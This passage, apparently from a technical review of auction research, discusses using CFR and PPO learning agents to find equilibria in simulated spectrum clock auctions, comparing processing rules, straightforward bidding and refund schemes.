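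d'Eon and colleagues studied two bidders at a moment when both are tempted to swap. One product is a single full licence at $12 million. The other consists of four "encumbered" licences, each with 60% of the bandwidth, whose price has risen in two steps of 5% from $7 million to $7.72 million. Each bidder has been asking for three encumbered licences, six in total when only four exist. Bandwidth now costs less in the full licence, since $7.72 million for 60% works out at $12.9 million for the same amount. A bidder could therefore drop two encumbered licences and pick up the full one. Points are proportional to bandwidth, so dropping two encumbered licences frees 1.2 points, enough for the full licence at 1 point. Dropping one frees only 0.6.

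If one bidder asks to switch, it succeeds and the auction ends. If both ask, they want to drop four encumbered licences and the auctioneer can accept only two drops. Under the existing rule, drop-by-bidder, the auctioneer picks a bidder at random and processes its whole request first. Under the alternative, drop-by-licence, the auctioneer shuffles the four single-licence requests and accepts the first two. These come from different bidders two times in three, and then neither bidder can take the full licence. (The chances and revenues in this table are the author's own calculations, at the prices above.)

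| Rule when both ask to switch | Chance | What the bidders win | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-by-bidder | 1 | One gets the full licence and one encumbered, the other three encumbered | $42.9 million |
| Drop-by-licence | 1/3 | The same | $42.9 million |
| Drop-by-licence | 2/3 | Each gets two encumbered, and the full licence goes unsold | $30.9 million |

If bidders behaved the same way under both rules, drop-by-licence would cost the seller an average of $8 million per clash, but bidders who understand the rule have a reason to avoid clashing.

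### Modelling the auction

Canada's 600 MHz auction had ten bidders and 15 service areas, far too many for any current method to solve as a game. d'Eon and colleagues advise starting with a very small game and adding to it, but they warn against cutting the auction down to one product, because bidders would then have no other product to switch to. Even with the two products above, a bidder has ten possible packages (zero or one full licence, with zero to four encumbered ones), so it could make up to ten billion different sequences of bids in ten rounds. The researchers recommend setting opening prices and price steps so that auctions last no more than ten rounds. This limit leaves out little of importance, because real bidders often repeat the same bids for many rounds and make their important moves in a few.

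D'Eon and colleagues chose price steps of 5% for two bidders. In many real auctions, a bidder can name a price between the old and new ones at which it wants to drop a licence. Their model leaves this out, which they call perhaps their most significant simplification, so there is reason to keep the steps small.

Nothing in the rules stops two bidders from raising prices forever. People would never do this, but a learning agent has to try it to learn that it is a bad idea. The obvious remedy is a round limit with a penalty for everyone who reaches it, but this produced the empty threats by weak bidders described earlier. Suppose a strong bidder could win two licences with a profit of 5 on each, a weak bidder could win nothing, and both lose 100 at the limit. The weak bidder's policy is to keep bidding until the strong bidder leaves it a licence. The strong bidder's best response is to give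 up one licence and keep a profit of 5. This is a Nash equilibrium because the weak bidder never has to carry out its threat, although if the strong bidder refused, the weak bidder would do better to quit than to lose 100.

d'Eon and colleagues instead ruled out bids that are strictly dominated by dropping out, so every bidder has to leave once prices are high enough. They considered budget limits less realistic, since a company can often find the money for a licence worth more than its price. They also caution against allowing bids only on packages that a bidder genuinely values, because in some auctions such simple bidding is never optimal in equilibrium.

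Known valuations caused a different problem. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid and bidders know each other's values, the bidder with the highest value can bid exactly the second-highest value, and the losing bids are arbitrary. In a clock auction, bidders with the same knowledge can work out an acceptable split and ask for it immediately, which is why many early simulations ended after one round. Real companies could hardly agree so precisely without talking to each other.

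The remedy was to give each bidder several equally likely types. With seven types each, there are 49 combinations, but a bidder sees only its own type, so the number of situations it must distinguish grows much more slowly. Games with one type per bidder had 10 to 100 distinguishable situations, and games with seven had 500 to 700.

d'Eon and colleagues drew the types at random from a published model informed by Canada's 2014 auction. Each type has a critical share of the spectrum, between 35 and 50%, around which extra bandwidth is worth a lot. Far above or below it, extra bandwidth adds little. A half-finished switch can therefore be expensive. Three encumbered licences hold 53% of the bandwidth on sale, a completed switch leaves a bidder with 47%, and two encumbered licences hold only 35%.

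They redrew the values if the auction seemed likely to last too long, or if a bidder would win no licence in the best allocation at opening prices. This saved computing time, but it also removed the hopeless bidder whose arbitrary timing they use to explain why ties matter. The study therefore does not test secondary rewards on the worst form of the problem, though less extreme ties remained, such as those between dropping one licence and dropping all of them.

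### Training and the four-way comparison

The main algorithm was the sampling variant of CFR, which tries all of one bidder's actions on each pass and samples the other's. Two common refinements sped it up: resetting negative regrets to zero and giving later passes more weight. The other algorithm, PPO, used a neural network that applies the same calculation to every package instead of learning about each separately. PPO needed far more tuning. In 18 runs of each of 60 random combinations of settings, d'Eon and colleagues found that many combinations often ended far from equilibrium. They then used the best combination, which always reached a NashConv below 0.1.

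In each round the secondary reward was a penalty of 0 for the most profitable package at current prices, 1 for the least profitable, and an intermediate value for the rest. A penalty of up to 1 per round matters here because, in the games with seven types, two bidders who always chose the most profitable package could together gain at most 3.10 by switching to best responses. The general bound on secondary rewards would therefore give little reassurance, so it was important that d'Eon and colleagues removed the penalties before computing NashConv.

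D'Eon and colleagues added trembles only to the CFR variant. When the algorithm sampled an opponent's action, it chose one at random 1% of the time. The learner's own actions needed no trembles, because the algorithm tries them all anyway. If the trembles and the penalty favoured different actions, the penalty would usually have determined the choice, because a rival's 1% chance of a mistake in one round outweighs a penalty difference of 0.1 only if the mistake is worth more than 10 to the bidder. After training, they rounded the policies from both algorithms to pure ones.

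To see whether the two additions helped, they trained the CFR variant with both, with each one alone and with neither. They ran each of the four versions 100 times, using ten seeds on each of ten games that had five types per bidder. They computed NashConv at six points in each run.

All four versions consistently came close to equilibrium. Secondary rewards lowered NashConv early in training and led to an exact equilibrium more often. Trembles raised NashConv early on and made no difference later. d'Eon and colleagues kept both techniques because they thought trembles were likely to steer the bidders away from brittle equilibria.

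The comparison could not test that reasoning, because NashConv evaluates each bidder against the opponent it trained with. Cross-play could have tested it with little extra computation, since it needs no further training. Ten seeds of a two-bidder game give 90 pairings of a first bidder from one run with a second bidder from another. If trembles work as intended, profits and revenue should change less after re-pairing for bidders trained with them. The experiment's data therefore support secondary rewards, but the case for trembles still rests on theory.

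### What the rule change did

The main experiment used 25 sets of values, five for each number of types. Each set defined one game under each rule, and both algorithms ran ten times on every game, for a total of 1,000 runs. d'Eon and colleagues discarded 24 runs with a NashConv above 0.1. NashConv was exactly zero in 904 of the remaining 976 runs. They then simulated 10,000 auctions with the policies from each remaining run to average over types and random draws.

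With three or more types per bidder, drop-by-licence could produce longer auctions, higher revenue and lower welfare than drop-by-bidder. Welfare here is the total value of the licences to the bidders who win them. Payments don't affect it because they only move money from bidders to the seller. Lower welfare therefore means that some licences went unsold or went to bidders who valued them less.

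The bidders had changed their behaviour to suit the rule. Under drop-by-bidder, two bidders who try to switch together face a lottery in which one succeeds and the other keeps its three licences. Under drop-by-licence, they are more likely to lose a licence each and get nothing in return, so the bidders avoided switching at the same time. No equilibrium under this rule involved such a lottery. To avoid a clash, bidders often waited while prices rose. From the starting prices, one more round adds about $1.5 million to the cost of the four encumbered licences.

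With one type per bidder, the difference between the rules disappeared. Each bidder knows its rival's values and, in equilibrium, its rival's plan, so in most games the two can avoid switching together under either rule. An analyst who assumed known valuations to save time would have concluded that the rule does not matter. With two types, the results were mixed, and in three of the five games no equilibrium led to a lottery.

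d'Eon and colleagues also simulated straightforward bidders, who ask in each round for the package that is most profitable at current prices and ignore what may happen next. These bidders behave the same way whatever the processing rule, so the auctions were equally long. They often clashed, and under drop-by-licence a licence often went unsold. Drop-by-bidder therefore brought in more revenue, the opposite of the result with trained bidders. The welfare ranking did not reverse, since drop-by-bidder came out ahead in both cases.

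The trained result is more credible, because straightforward bidding was not an equilibrium in these games. With seven types, the NashConv of straightforward bidding ranged from 0.18 to 3.10. *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) studies how one bidder who knows everything could bid when all its rivals bid straightforwardly. If the rivals treat licences as substitutes in a technical sense, this bidder does best by asking for the same package throughout, even when price changes make another package look more profitable for the moment.

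### Three bidders

d'Eon and colleagues then added a third bidder and a fifth encumbered licence, and raised the price step to 20% to keep the games manageable. The ranking changed again. Drop-by-bidder now led to longer auctions, higher revenue and higher welfare. They suggest that under this rule all three bidders can safely try to switch, which leaves room for more competition in the next round.

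Counting the requests supports this explanation. Three bidders with three encumbered licences each want nine when five exist, so the auctioneer can accept four drops. If all three ask to drop two, drop-by-bidder lets two of them complete their requests. Both then want the single full licence, and the auction continues. Under drop-by-licence, the four accepted drops come from all three bidders in 12 of the 15 possible combinations. One bidder then gets the full licence, two have lost an encumbered licence for nothing, and the auction ends. (These counts are the author's own.)

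The experiment still does not show that the number of bidders caused the reversal, because the supply, the price step and the range of values changed too. Some of the evidence is also unchecked, because d'Eon and colleagues report outcomes for all 100 runs of the CFR variant but could compute NashConv within an hour for only 46. Of those, 36 were exact equilibria and none had a NashConv above 0.03, but the 54 runs whose search did not finish may have been harder to solve in other ways.

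PPO failed on these games. d'Eon and colleagues could compute NashConv for 37 of its 50 runs. Almost all the values were above 3, and most were above 10. They suspect PPO's settings needed retuning, which is hard in a larger game where each measurement of NashConv may take an hour or more.

### How to report several equilibria

Different seeds often led to different equilibria of the same game. d'Eon and colleagues say they would have drawn very different conclusions if they had looked at only one equilibrium per game. They recommend reporting the range of outcomes and ignoring how often each equilibrium turned up, because the frequencies depend on the algorithm. The exception is when there is some other reason to think one equilibrium more plausible. Suppose the CFR variant ends at a revenue of 40 in nine runs out of ten, and PPO does in two out of ten. If the analyst runs both equally often,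 55% of all runs end at 40. If CFR gets four times as many runs, 76% do. The percentage depends on how the analyst divides the runs, so it can't be read as the probability of that revenue in a real auction.

Frequencies can also reflect unfinished training. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, a seller has two periods to sell an item to a buyer who values it at 100 or 200. If the chance of a high value is above one half, the seller should open with the higher of two prices. At a chance of 55%, CFR's policies did so only 40% of the time on average over ten seeds. Their NashConv averaged about 24, so they had not reached an equilibrium, and the 40% would have been a mistaken forecast. The survey also notes that starting values determined which equilibrium emerged in several macroeconomic studies, none of which tested other starting values.

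The case for using frequencies is much stronger when the real participants also learn. Advertisers on search engines bid in an auction for every search, often through software that adjusts to results. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) treats these bidders as learners because assuming that they have reached an equilibrium is often unrealistic. It infers what each advertiser is willing to pay from how that advertiser adapts. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) studies which of several equilibria the bidding process selects. In such a market, an equilibrium with a large basin of attraction is more likely in practice, provided that the simulated learners resemble the real ones.

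That condition is hard to meet because starting estimates and learning rates can change which outcome learners reach, so the analyst would need to know roughly what software the bidders use. The learners may also not reach any equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (2023) notes that independent learning does not reach a Nash equilibrium in general. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), revenue was within 10% of the equilibrium prediction in 32% of simulated settings in one experiment and 82% in another. For these markets, the distribution of simulated outcomes is a better forecast than a range of equilibria.

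Spectrum auctions are different because no real process corresponds to the training run. A country holds one every few years, the rules usually change in between, and bidders prepare with a few mock auctions instead of millions of practice rounds. The advice to report a range is therefore sound for these auctions.

A range can only widen as the analyst adds runs, and ten runs have a 60% chance of missing an equilibrium that one run in twenty reaches. The report should therefore give the number of runs and show each algorithm's results separately. Ranges may also not show which of two rules would raise more revenue. If revenue lies between 40 and 46 under one rule and between 43 and 50 under another, the second has the better worst case and the better best case, but it could still bring in less. d'Eon and colleagues claim only that drop-by-licence "can produce" longer auctions and higher revenue.

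They suggest finding more equilibria by borrowing methods that deliberately search for varied solutions. An equilibrium that is hard to find may be implausible, but the algorithm may equally be bad at finding it.

### Threats and scale

Policies with a NashConv of zero can still contain threats in situations that never arise. For example, a trained bidder may have learned to push prices to unprofitable levels if its rival does not cooperate in an early round. d'Eon and colleagues regard such policies as unrealistic, since no sensible company would go bankrupt to punish a competitor. Ruling out dominated bids limits how severe a threat can be, and trembles give bidders some practice in unusual situations, but neither guarantees sensible behaviour there. A sequential equilibrium would exclude empty threats, and d'Eon and colleagues call for learning algorithms that reach one.

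An analyst can look for threats directly by forcing a bidder to depart from its policy in an early round and checking whether its rival's replies are best responses from that point on. The pricing studies similarly used forced price cuts.

The games were also small. Even those with three bidders had at most 40,000 distinguishable situations, while Canada's 3500 MHz auction covered hundreds of products. It is also unclear why the CFR variant worked so well. It consistently found pure Nash equilibria or came very close, although theory guarantees only a much weaker kind of equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum. Without an explanation, we cannot be sure that it would do as well in larger auctions.

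### Simulating a whole auction with straightforward bidders

In *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (December 2025), Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues took the opposite approach, modelling Canada's 2023 auction of the 3800 MHz band at its full scale of 4,099 licences but without strategic bidders. They argue that learning methods cannot yet handle realistic spectrum auctions and that multiple equilibria make the predictions ambiguous.

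The government publishes every bid from every round. Jalili Shani and colleagues assumed that each company always asked for its most profitable package, and used linear programming to find the lowest values that would explain its bids. They then simulated the auction with straightforward bidders who had these values. Four of the five companies they examined won exactly what they had won in reality, and the fifth won nearly the same. Simulated revenue was C$1.90 billion, 6% below the actual C$2.03 billion. For the 3500 MHz auction, the same procedure again reproduced the allocation almost exactly, with revenue about 10% too low. Some shortfall is expected because the method picks the lowest possible values.

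The fit is impressive, but the researchers estimated the values from the same auction they then reproduced, which they acknowledge comes close to overfitting. They also smoothed the data by removing cases in which a company reduced its demand for a product and later increased it. They describe such reversals as typical of strategic bidding, so the smoothing removed some of the evidence against their assumption.

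Assuming that companies bid straightforwardly is a greater problem when the rules change. Jalili Shani and colleagues used their model to test a new design, in which companies could get licences more cheaply by promising to cover more of the population within five years. The simulations predicted coverage for 3.3 million more people and about 16% less revenue. However, straightforward bidders do not look for ways to exploit a new rule. A company that looked ahead might, for example, switch between the cheap and expensive versions of a licence to hold prices down, which this model could not show. In d'Eon and colleagues' auctions, the same assumption reversed the effect of a rule change on revenue.

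The two approaches could be combined. Jalili Shani and colleagues suggest computing equilibria from the bidder values they estimated. An analyst could train bidders with those values on a small part of the auction, such as two companies and two regions, and check whether they still bid straightforwardly under the new rule. If they do, the full-scale simulation becomes more credible.

### Comparing learned bidders with theory

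d'Eon and colleagues had no known solution to compare their equilibria with. Nelson, Stanick and colleagues (2026), in *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions*, chose a clock auction simple enough to solve on paper and then trained bidders on it with a similar variant of CFR.

The auction sells one object. Each bidder receives a private signal that is high with probability 0.3, and the object's value to every bidder is the total number of high signals. The price starts at 0 and rises in steps of 0.5. Staying in for another round costs a bidder up to 0.1, for instance in network fees to confirm its bid on a blockchain. The seller can promise to refund these costs in some rounds, and wants to know which refunds would keep bidders in and bring in at least as much revenue as they cost.

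Nelson and colleagues compared the predicted equilibria with 150 sets of policies learned in 120 training runs with two, three or four bidders. In 141 sets, every on-path probability of staying was within five percentage points of the prediction. The nine exceptions all had four bidders and no refunds. Their probabilities were off by up to 12 points, yet no bidder could gain more than 0.00025 by switching to a best response. This is expected near a mixed equilibrium, where a bidder loses almost nothing by getting the probabilities wrong. Revenue was within 0.0011 of the prediction in every case, so these errors hardly affected the forecast.

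Many of the predicted policies are mixed, so Nelson and colleagues analysed CFR's average policy without rounding it. Rounding would have seriously distorted the policy. For example, with two bidders, a cost of 0.1 and no refunds, two bidders with high signals should stay with probabilities of 87%, 100% and 60% at the three prices after the opening round. If these probabilities were rounded, both bidders would always stay and reach the top price of 2, the object's full value, after each had spent 0.3 on staying since the opening round.

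The refund schemes also ranked correctly with the learned bidders. Theory predicts that with two bidders and low costs, the seller does best to refund only the last decision. In the example with a cost of 0.1, this earns the seller 0.136 on average, compared with 0.125 without refunds and 0.066 if it refunds everything. With the learned bidders, refunding only the last decision came first among the four schemes in all 15 combinations of cost and random seed. Nelson and colleagues then searched 625 refund schedules for a four-bidder auction that the theory does not cover. The best refunded half the cost in the second round and a quarter in the third, and earned the seller about 4% more than offering no refunds.

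These results are good evidence that CFR can find a predicted equilibrium, but they do not show that it would select that equilibrium over others. The theory covers only symmetric play after the opening round, and all the bidders learned from one shared table of regrets, which forced them to play symmetrically too. Once two bidders have revealed high signals, the remaining auction also has an equilibrium in which one stays at every price and the other leaves at once. By the author's calculation, the object would then sell for 0.5, compared with an average of 1.39 under symmetric play with no refunds and a cost of 0.1. Training each bidder with its own table would show whether independent learners ever settle on the lower price.
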